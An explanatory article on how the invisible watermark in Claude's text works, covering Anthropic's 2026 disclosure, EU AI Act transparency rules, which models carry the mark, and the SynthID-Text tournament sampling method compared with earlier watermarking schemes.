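# How Anthropic's invisible watermark in Claude's text works

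## What is a text watermark, and what did Anthropic announce?

A text watermark is a pattern in the wording of machine-written text. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who has the right secret number can test a passage for it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disclosed that new Claude models would watermark all their text to comply with European transparency rules. Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google was already using in its Gemini models.

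### The disclosure

Anthropic announced the watermark in a help-centre article, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, in the privacy and legal section of its support site. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, dates the article to 10 August 2026. The Register reported on it the next day, and other outlets followed, including SiliconANGLE with *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). In the first version, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduced on 11 August, Anthropic was still "planning to put those commitments into practice". The company did not yet offer a detector and gave no date for one.

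Users objected within days. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reduces their complaints to four: that the mark degrades the output, that it secretly encodes the user's identity, that anyone can remove it, and that nobody can. The last two cannot both be true. Anthropic had also turned the mark on by default, and users could not turn it off.

On 14 August Anthropic published a longer post, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), answering questions the company had received. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, a lecture recorded that month, Raschka recalls that the first version was much shorter and that the post was updated a couple of times, so quotations from the first days may not match later copies.

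Anthropic updated the post again on 1 September, the day it launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These were the first new models to carry the watermark, as TechSpot reported. Anthropic also kept revising the help article, which now describes a detection API (an interface that lets other software submit text for checking). The API is in private preview, open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and to some business customers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) noted that the article's coverage table listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 without a text watermark on 23 September and with one by 8 November.

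### What Anthropic promised

Across the help article and the post, Anthropic makes these assurances about the text watermark:

- It is imperceptible. A reader cannot tell marked text from unmarked text.
- It travels with the words when someone copies and pastes them, and may persist through some editing.
- It has no practical impact on the quality or content of what Claude writes.
- It adds nothing to the text, and there are no hidden characters.
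- It uses no extra tokens, the units in which Anthropic bills for text, so the price stays the same. The effect on speed is negligible.
- It carries no identifying information, and nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat.

The first three are in the help article. The last three appear only in the post and seem to be replies to the complaints. Anthropic is not quite consistent about quality. It promises no "practical" impact in the post's opening summary, but later denies any impact at all.

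Nemecek and colleagues point out that published research is broadly consistent with these assurances. However, researchers tested the general method on models that anyone can download, and Anthropic has not disclosed the settings it uses in Claude.

### How a language model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Raschka, whose books teach readers to build such models from scratch, goes through the process with the prompt "the capital of Germany is". Software first converts the prompt into numbers. The model takes in those numbers and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, which in current models can run to 250,000 entries. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

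p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it at random, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up in about a fifth of draws. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

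After "the capital of Germany is", the draw almost always produces "Berlin". In Raschka's demonstration, where "Berlin" had a probability of about 99.9%, ten thousand draws produced it 9,997 times and a nonsense fragment three times. A real model would give "Berlin" an even higher probability.

Anthropic's own example is "The weather today was cold and…", a sentence that could continue in several ways. A model would almost never choose "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both natural, and the reader will hardly care which one appears. Without a watermark, an ordinary random number determines the choice. A model could instead always take the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding, but then it would end this sentence the same way every time.

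Engineers commonly adjust the draw in three ways. Temperature is the T in the formula. A value below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the draw becomes greedy decoding. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their probabilities add up to at least p. After either cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

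The table below applies each setting to the weather sentence. The 55% for "overcast" is an illustrative figure from Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), because Anthropic has not published Claude's real odds. The other starting figures are also made up, and the table omits the thousands of very unlikely tokens.

| Setting | overcast | grey | damp | bright | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
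| Temperature 1, no cut | 55.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.54 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 74.7% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.97 bits |
| Top-k of 3 | 57.9% | 31.6% | 10.5% | 0 | 1.32 bits |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.94 bits |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how much real choice a distribution contains. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. A certainty has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1, and a choice among four equally likely words has 2. Real choices often have much less entropy than the maximum. When Desyatirikov asked Claude Fable 5.1 to pick one of four listed words, the entropy of its choice was between 0.6 and 0.95 bits.

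Entropy matters because the watermark works only through such choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the only correct continuation is "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99.9% and one other word the remaining 0.1%, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, which leaves almost no choice for a watermark to influence. Anthropic accordingly describes the mark as sparser in factual passages and generally sparser in code, where a different term might break the program.

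In a footnote to its help article, Anthropic warns that six older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that changing the temperature leaves less entropy for a watermark to use. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, the documentation for Claude on Amazon's cloud, temperature runs from 0 to 1 and the default is 1, so any change lowers it, which reduces entropy. The cause could also be something in Anthropic's software. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic dropped support for all three settings with Claude Opus 4.7, so the issue doesn't arise with newer models.

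### What the secret key does

Computers rarely use true randomness for a draw like this. They usually use a generator that calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In Raschka's illustration, the model always continues the weather sentence with "overcast" when the seed is 42 and with "grey" when it is 99. Someone who sees only the finished sentence can't tell which seed the software used, or whether it used a fixed seed.

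A watermark takes advantage of this. Instead of using an arbitrary seed, the software calculates one from a secret number, called the key, and the few words that come just before. The calculation is a pseudorandom function, which always returns the same result for the same key and words. If one word or one digit of the key changes, the new result has no visible relation to the old one. The results look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the calculation at every position in a text and check whether the words fit the results.

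Anthropic explains the idea with a board game. Suppose Monopoly players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice, starting at a random place far along. The game plays no differently, but someone with a record of the moves could work out that they probably came from pi. The comparison is good except that the digits of pi come in a fixed order whatever the players do, while Claude's seed depends on the preceding words. A detector can therefore start checking in the middle of a text without knowing where the original began.

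A word such as "grey" may fit the key in one sentence and not in the next, depending on what precedes it, so the key is not a list of favourite words. Every illustrates the check with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could each have been replaced by a similar one. Seven of the eight match the key in the version written with it, while four match by chance in an ordinary version. If each word had an even chance of matching, about one in 28 such unmarked paragraphs would have seven or more matches, which is far too many to justify an accusation. A usable detector needs a longer text with many more of these word choices.

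### Hidden characters, file labels and style detectors

Much of the suspicion in August concerned a cruder technique, in which a company marks a text by scattering invisible characters through it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display, includes characters that take up no visible space. In 2025, as Nemecek and colleagues recount, people discovered such characters in text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI attributed to a by-product of training. A simple search-and-replace deletes them, but it can't remove a statistical watermark, because the visible words themselves carry it. Anyone can find hidden characters by inspecting a text one character at a time, which makes Anthropic's assurance about them unusually easy for outsiders to check. Nemecek and colleagues report that they found it accurate.

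File metadata is different from a text watermark. When Claude produces an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a signed note recording Claude's involvement, but a paragraph pasted into an email has no such note. The note accompanies the content without being part of it, and it can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format.

Third, readers may confuse the watermark with AI-text detectors such as Pangram. Their makers do not have Anthropic's key. These detectors look for signs of machine authorship in the writing itself, such as Anthropic's two examples, overuse of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and of the word "quietly". Some are classifiers, programs that have learned from samples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The accuracy of both kinds depends on how much machine prose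 differs from human prose, and a user can reduce that difference by asking for another style. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of this type in 2023 because of low accuracy. Researchers have also found that such tools wrongly flag non-native writers of English more often, because a restricted vocabulary makes text look predictable.

That record does not carry over directly to a watermark detector, which looks for traces of a key and ignores style. Its operator can set the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, by choosing how strong a match must be to count. A style-based tool can flag text from any company's model, but Anthropic's key works only for Claude, so a passage from Gemini would come back unmarked, as a passage by a human writer should.

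## Which Claude models carry the mark, and what does EU law require?

As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models whose text carries the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. It introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, but it also marks a lot of text that the Act doesn't require it to mark.

### What Article 50(2) requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and the transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. If the system generates audio, images, video or text, the provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically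 feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that embeds a mark but offers no way to detect it has not complied with the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their primary reference.

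Article 50(2) does not require a visible label. Another paragraph covers visible labels and applies to organisations that publish deepfakes, or that publish AI text on matters of public interest without human review and editorial responsibility.

The duty applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU, including an American company like Anthropic. It can also apply to a provider that does not, if people in the EU use its system's output.

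The Commission interprets the marking duty as excluding source code and comments integral to it, single words and captions, messages that pass between programs without a person reading them, and a model's intermediate reasoning. It also exempts grammar corrections and translations, as minor changes to existing material. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that go beyond light polishing and change the text's style, structure and meaning.

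Systems on the market before 2 August had a transition period until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker traces the December date to the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Fines for non-compliance can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

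### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not prescribe a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) details how a provider can comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office published the Code on 10 June after three rounds of consultation. Signing it is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. A company that uses its own methods instead has to show that they are adequate, and the Commission notes that different national authorities will assess this individually.

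The Code requires most content, including images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document, to carry both signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, has nowhere to put metadata, so it needs only the watermark. A provider may also log everything its system writes and compare suspect passages with the log, but a log alone does not satisfy the Code. A signatory can use a different technique only if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well.

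The Code exempts very short text, which its glossary defines as text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters chose that figure because existing techniques have at least basic reliability at that length, and they expect it to fall as methods improve. Providers may still mark shorter text. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, including three-line replies, though these probably contain too few word choices for anyone to detect the watermark.

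The Code also lists changes that a mark should survive. For text, these include:

- replacing words with synonyms
- swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets
- inserting or deleting characters
- paraphrasing
- translating the text into another language and back
- printing and scanning it

Signatories must also test their marks against people who deliberately try to remove or copy them. These demanding requirements apply only "to the extent technically feasible", and Anthropic concedes that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation may leave no detectable mark. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and signatories use their own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones, so two companies could both comply with detectors of quite different accuracy.

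A provider of Anthropic's size must offer its detector at no charge, but for free-form text it may limit access to verified experts while the technique remains less reliable. Any replacement detector must still detect older marks.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They might agree on a standard interface that routes a passage to the right company's detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content indicating which detector to use, or run a joint detector. Without such a measure, a fact-checker with a passage of unknown origin has to try each company's detector in turn.

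### How coverage grew from August to December

In its original help article, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World quoted, Anthropic promised to watermark every Claude model it released in the EU on or after 2 August, starting at launch. In a 14 August post, it added that older models would follow "over the coming months". Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were the first to carry the watermark, on 1 September. Later that month, Desyatirikov noted that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had no text watermark.

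Shortly before 10 November, the support table listed 18 models, at least 14 of them with a text watermark. For three of those 14, Anthropic was still finishing the rollout on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude. By 3 December, the day after the transition period ended, the table listed 19 models, all with the mark.

| Claude models | Text watermark in early November | On Anthropic's products, 3 December | Through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, 3 December |
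| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5; Opus 4.7 | Yes, with Bedrock unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, with Bedrock unfinished | Yes, with a warning about settings | Yes, with the same warning |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | Probably not | Yes, with a warning about settings | Yes, with the same warning |
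| Opus 3 | Not listed | Yes, with a warning about settings | None listed |

The "probably not" reflects some doubt about the November table, which gave those four models one tick each. The tick most likely referred to file metadata, because Anthropic's warning about settings did not yet mention those models. But Desyatirikov recorded a text watermark for Haiku 4.5 by 8 November, so Anthropic may have been revising the table that week.

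Anthropic did not mark text retroactively. A report written with Haiku 4.5 in mid-September has no watermark, even though the table now shows the model as covered. Anyone testing an older document therefore needs to know which Claude model produced it and when.

### Why the mark appears in every product and every country

Anthropic applies the watermark "at the model level", meaning that software uses the watermark's key when it draws each token from the next-token distribution. The mark does not come from training the models to write in a particular way. Bontcheva and colleagues also use "model watermarking" for a mark that software introduces while the model is generating text, as distinct from one that a company adds to finished text.

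The chat app, the API, the programming tool Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Tag and the three cloud platforms that offer Claude all get their text from this same step, so it is already marked when it reaches the user. File metadata appears only where a platform lets Claude create files.

The Code encourages model-level marking because such marking helps other businesses comply. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it under its own name is also a provider under the Act. The European Commission allows such a company to rely on the underlying model's mark, but the company is still responsible for showing that its product complies. Anthropic advises these customers to make their own assessment.

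The watermarking software does not distinguish between text that the law covers and text that it exempts. The Commission exempts translations, but Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. Comments in code can carry it too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that drafts its own press release and uses Claude only to tidy or translate it. The release could test positive for Claude even though EU law did not require a mark. This is unlikely after light proofreading, because Claude chooses so few of the words.

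Anthropic also applies the watermark outside Europe because, it says, it does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region." It is still evaluating other approaches, and it has not explained what makes regional limits difficult. One problem is that an American office can generate a document and email it to Berlin. Because the Act can apply where people use the output, a filter based on the user's location might not be enough, although Anthropic does not make this argument.

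Users cannot switch the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and neither Anthropic's help article nor its post mentions a setting for it.

### The warning about temperature, top-p and top-k

A developer may still unintentionally weaken the watermark by changing these settings on one of the six older models that Anthropic warns about: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In the November version of the article, the warning covered only Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had added the other five by December, when the table showed a text watermark for all of them.

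No model from Opus 4.7 onwards has the warning, which fits OpenRouter's account that Anthropic removed all three settings with that model.

Anthropic does not explain what causes the effect or say how large it is. The mark might be slightly fainter or missing altogether, and a small change in temperature might matter much less than a large one. A developer therefore cannot rely on these settings to remove the watermark, and a negative test on text from one of these models is weaker evidence than usual that Claude was not involved.

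### What Google, OpenAI and other companies have done

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. Section 1 contains the Code's rules for providers. According to the European Commission (2026), its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Google was already watermarking Gemini's text. Its SynthID is now a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). In October Google released its public SynthID detector worldwide. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes the detector as a tool for images and videos, so it does not appear to let the public check text from Gemini.

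OpenAI chose a narrower scope than Anthropic. On 5 October it announced an invisible watermark for text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, but only in the EU. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain and that API customers anywhere in the world can opt in. Claude's API customers do not have this choice. OpenAI evidently considers its method of separating EU users good enough, but it might not meet Anthropic's standard of "durable".

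OpenAI also goes further than the Commission's guidelines require by marking code, which the guidelines exempt, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026).

OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and it is opening its detector to researchers first (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026). Southern reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) that OpenAI's own tests showed editing can weaken the mark.

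Meta, Microsoft and Mistral made the same commitment to watermark free-form text when they signed Section 1. The Code lets each company choose its own method.

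## How does a secret key choose Claude's words?

SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, draws many candidate words from the next-token distribution at each step and runs a knockout tournament among them. The secret key helps determine the winner. The steps below come from the paper that presented the method, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Anthropic may have chosen other settings for Claude.

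### From the key to a seed

The seed comes from the key and the words just before. Dathathri and colleagues calculated it with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length, and they used the last four tokens:

seed = hash(last four tokens, key)

Suppose Claude has written "The weather today was cold and", and each word is one token. The last four tokens are "today was cold and". If the next word is "overcast", the window for the following seed is "was cold and overcast".

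At the start of a reply, the published algorithm takes some or all of the four tokens from the user's prompt. So someone who has only the reply can't recompute the seeds for its first four tokens, but can recompute all the later ones.

If the seed were only used to start an ordinary random number generator, the watermark would be very hard to check. An ordinary draw divides the range from 0 to 1 among the words in proportion to their probabilities. If "overcast" has the part up to 0.6 and "grey" has the rest, a random number of 0.55 produces "overcast". A checker with the key could recompute the 0.55, but would need the model and everything it had read, including the prompt, to find where the boundary lay. In *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026), a blogger recalls assuming that watermarks worked this way, then realising that detection would more or less mean running the model again.

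### A score for every candidate

SynthID-Text avoids this problem by giving each possible next token a score, called the g-value, that doesn't depend on the token's probability. The software hashes the seed together with the token and the number of the tournament round. If the hash is in the upper half of its possible range, the g-value is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Desyatirikov defines the g-value more compactly as the remainder when the hash is divided by 2. Under either definition, a token has an even chance of scoring 1. Dathathri and colleagues also experimented with g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but mainly used the two-valued kind.

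Each token gets a new g-value in every round. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so "overcast" has a string of 30 zeros and ones at this point in the sentence and a different string at the next position.

The model's probabilities affect which word is chosen but not any word's g-values, so a checker who has the key needs only the text to recompute those values.

### The tournament

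The software draws the candidates from the next-token distribution after applying temperature, top-k and top-p, so a word that top-k has removed can't enter the tournament. A likely word usually enters many times. A tournament with m rounds starts with 2^m candidates, because each round eliminates half of them.

The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher g-value for that round wins, and the software breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them using the next round's g-values. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

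Here is a tournament with three rounds and eight candidates. It uses the made-up odds from the earlier weather example: 55% for "overcast", 30% for "grey", 10% for "damp" and 5% for "bright". Suppose that the eight draws produce "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "damp" once, and that the key gives these g-values:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
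| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| damp | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "overcast" meets "grey" twice and wins both times. "Damp" beats the third "grey", and the other two copies of "overcast" meet each other. That leaves three copies of "overcast" and one "damp". In the second round, two copies of "overcast" meet, and "damp" beats the third copy. In the final, "overcast" beats "damp" 1 to 0, so Claude's sentence continues with "overcast".

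"Grey" had good scores for the last two rounds, but it had already been eliminated. "Damp" reached the final with a single entry, although it would usually lose to a word with four entries. The winner is therefore likely to be a word with a high probability under the model and more ones than average. A detector measures this surplus of ones over a long text.

### One round in numbers

An example with two words and one round shows the effect on the probabilities. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "overcast" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are "grey" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The software draws one of each with the remaining probability of 0.48, and the g-values affect the choice only in that case.

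| g-value of "overcast" | g-value of "grey" | Winner when the two meet | Chance that Claude writes "overcast" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | overcast | 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | grey | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | either, with even odds | 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | either, with even odds | 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the probability of "overcast" is the average of 0.84, 0.36, 0.60 and 0.60, which is 0.60. This matches the model's original probability, even though individual rows differ from it in half of the cases.

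The same calculation works for any number of words:

new p(x) = p(x) × [1 + g(x) − Σ p(y)g(y)]

Here p(x) is the probability of word x before the round and g(x) is its g-value. The sum over all words is the total probability of those that scored 1, which we call G. A word that scored 1 beats any word that scored 0 and wins half of its matches against words that also scored 1, which multiplies its probability by 2 − G. A word that scored 0 can win only against another word that scored 0, and does so half the time, which multiplies its probability by 1 − G. For "overcast" in the first row of the table, p(x) and G are both 0.6, so the formula gives 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84.

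Averaged over all possible seeds, the formula gives p(x). Each word scores 1 for half of the seeds, so g(x) averages ½. G also averages ½, so the two cancel.

Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion, which means that each word's probability, averaged over seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. It is the weakest of the paper's several guarantees, and the stronger ones cover whole responses.

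The property depends on having exactly two candidates in each match. If there were three, "overcast" would have a probability of 0.936 when only it scored 1, because it would lose only if all three draws were "grey". When only "grey" scored 1, the probability of "overcast" would be 0.216. Including the two ties, the average would be 0.588, so "overcast" would appear slightly less often than it would without the watermark.

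In exchange, the mark would be stronger. The word Claude writes has a g-value of 1 in 62% of cases with two candidates and 68% with three, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues offer matches of more than two candidates as a "distortionary" configuration, for when detection matters more than quality. Google uses the non-distortionary configuration in Gemini.

### Thirty rounds without a billion candidates

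A tournament with 30 rounds would need 2^30 (1,073,741,824) candidates for every token of text. Actually running it would be impractical, and the one-round formula makes it unnecessary.

Each first-round winner is in effect a draw from the new probabilities. Winners of different matches don't affect one another, so the second round works like the first but starts from these new probabilities. The software can apply the formula once for each round, using that round's g-values, and then draw a single token from the final distribution. In their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used top-k to keep the 100 most probable tokens, so thirty rounds take 3,000 small updates instead of a billion draws.

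Suppose the first round has raised the probability of "overcast" to 0.84. If only "overcast" scores 1 in the second round, the formula gives 0.84 × 1.16 = 0.974. If only "grey" scores 1, it gives 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.706. A tie leaves it at 0.84. The average of the four equally likely cases is still 0.84, so neither the second round nor any later round adds bias. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem from the supplement to the *Nature* paper. The theorem holds for any number of rounds, provided each round's g-values are independent of those in the other rounds.

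The effect of each round shrinks as one word pulls ahead. In this example, a round that isn't a tie raises or lowers the probability of "overcast" by p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 in the first round but only 0.13 once "overcast" has reached 0.84. Dathathri and colleagues describe this in terms of entropy, with each round leaving less available choice for the next. By the thirtieth round, for most seeds, nearly all the probability is on a single word. That word is "overcast" for about 60% of those seeds and "grey" for about 40%.

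The formula also barely changes the probabilities of near-certain words. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% after "Principia", a round in which only the alternative scores 1 lowers it to 99.8%.

All this adds little computing time. Dathathri and colleagues measured 15.527 milliseconds per token for Gemma 7B, a small Google model, without the tournament and 15.615 with a tournament of 30 rounds, an increase of 0.57%. The calculation takes no longer for a larger model with the same vocabulary, so its share of the total should be smaller for a model like Claude.

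Speculative sampling, a common way of speeding up large models, complicates watermarking. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues give two ways to combine it with the watermark. One keeps the mark at full strength but may slow the model down, while the other preserves the speed but may weaken the mark. Anthropic says in its post that the watermark's effect on speed is negligible but doesn't mention speculative sampling, so readers can't tell whether Claude's mark is weaker in exchange for that speed.

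### Does the watermark favour certain words?

Two common descriptions of this kind of watermark seem to conflict. In one, the software favours words that the key singles out. In the other, it leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness. Nemecek and colleagues use both in the same paper, first describing a mechanism that "slightly favors" certain words and later putting SynthID-Text in the family that leaves the next-token distribution untouched. Anthropic says that the watermark "only changes the source of the randomness", but also refers to its "nudge".

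Both descriptions are correct, the first for a single seed and the second for the average over all seeds. If a seed gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, it favours "overcast", and one round raises that word's chance from 60% to 84%. Other seeds favour "grey", so the average chance of "overcast" remains 60%.

*Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* shows this with a less likely word. A model completes "My favorite fruit is" with "mango" 65% of the time, "banana" 20%, "coconut" 10% and "papaya" 5%. One round raises the chance of "papaya" to 9.75% if it is the only fruit that scores 1, and lowers it to 0.25% if it is the only one that scores 0. More rounds widen this range, but the chance of "papaya" still averages 5% over all possible g-values.

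The same blog post argues that a swing from 0.25% to 9.75% is not a distortion, because an ordinary random number generator causes a larger one. Once it has produced its number, the chance of "papaya" is either 0% or 100%. Nobody considers that a distortion, since the generator was equally likely to produce any other number. The argument is persuasive as long as the seeds behave like random numbers.

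It also explains Anthropic's claim that the watermark won't make Claude write "nubilous", a rare synonym for "overcast". If the model gives a word no chance, the formula's multiplication leaves it at zero. If "nubilous" has a one-in-a-million chance, the seeds will select it once in a million times on average, as an ordinary draw would.

The guarantee holds on average over all possible seeds, but a company that uses a single fixed key has only one seed for each group of four tokens. After "today was cold and", such a system would lean the same way every time, perhaps towards "grey". Desyatirikov calls this "a stable direction of preference". After "it was cold and", the system could lean away from "grey". The leanings therefore average out across many different phrases, and a user who repeats one prompt many times won't get the full benefit. Dathathri and colleagues reduce the problem within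 a response by leaving the mark out when the same four tokens recur.

### Aaronson's scheme

The idea of choosing words pseudorandomly is older than SynthID-Text. It goes back to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, who described it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype.

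Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, states the rule exactly. The software hashes the key and the last few tokens, three for example, to get a seed. From the seed it calculates a number U(x) between 0 and 1 for every token x in the vocabulary. It then writes the token with the largest value of

p(x) / −log U(x)

Suppose the seed gives "overcast" a U of 0.5 and "grey" a U of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the value for "overcast" is 0.6 / 0.693 = 0.87, and the value for "grey" is 0.4 / 0.223 = 1.79. Claude would write "grey", although the model gives it a lower probability. If the two words had equal U values, Claude would write "overcast" because of its higher probability.

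This rule also preserves the model's probabilities on average. Turned upside down, the fraction becomes −log U(x) / p(x), which can be treated as a waiting time, and the word with the shortest wait is chosen. These waiting times follow the same statistical law as the time until the next radioactive decay. Each word's rate is its probability, so more probable words have shorter waits on average. When several such processes run side by side, the chance that each finishes first is proportional to its rate. "Overcast" has a rate of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, so "overcast" is chosen 60% of the time.

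Under Aaronson's rule, a single seed fully determines the choice. In the tournament, two-valued g-values can tie, so some ordinary randomness remains, though not much after 30 rounds.

A checker can recompute every U(x) from the text and the key, without the prompt. A reader commenting on Aaronson's 2026 post, *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, asked how this could work when the detector doesn't know the probabilities. Aaronson replied that this was, in some sense, the main technical problem the scheme had solved. He said it favours certain short sequences of tokens regardless of the prompt, while still appearing to sample from the same distribution.

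OpenAI never deployed the scheme. According to Aaronson, its leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor whose model had no watermark. Google DeepMind then built something Aaronson calls "very similar". Dathathri and colleagues adopted the earlier method of hashing a key with the last few tokens, but they credit their own tournament with making the mark easier to detect.

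### The green list

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a different approach in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Their software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the lists are equally long and the model may write only green tokens. A human writer who doesn't know the lists will choose a red token about half the time, so even a short passage with no red tokens is suspicious.

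This "hard" rule can ruin a sentence. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", but it may be on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend a "soft" rule, which adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, this multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. A near-certain word such as "Obama" will usually still be chosen even when it is red, but the added constant can easily change the choice between "overcast" and "grey".

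The soft rule changes the model's probabilities on average. With δ = 2, one of the values that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, e^δ is about 7.4. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, the probability of "overcast" rises from 60% to 92% if only "overcast" is green, falls to 17% if only "grey" is green, and stays at 60% if both words have the same colour. If each word is equally likely to be green or red, the average probability of "overcast" is 57%.

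| Method | Chance of "overcast" for different seeds | Average over seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthID-Text, one round with two candidates | 36%, 60% or 84% | 60% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 0% or 100% | 60% |
| Soft green list, δ = 2 | 17%, 60% or 92% | 57% |

The shift of three percentage points systematically favors the less likely word, and using more seeds won't cancel it out. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) call a method "unbiased" if it keeps the 60% average. They count SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme as unbiased and treat the green list as an exception.

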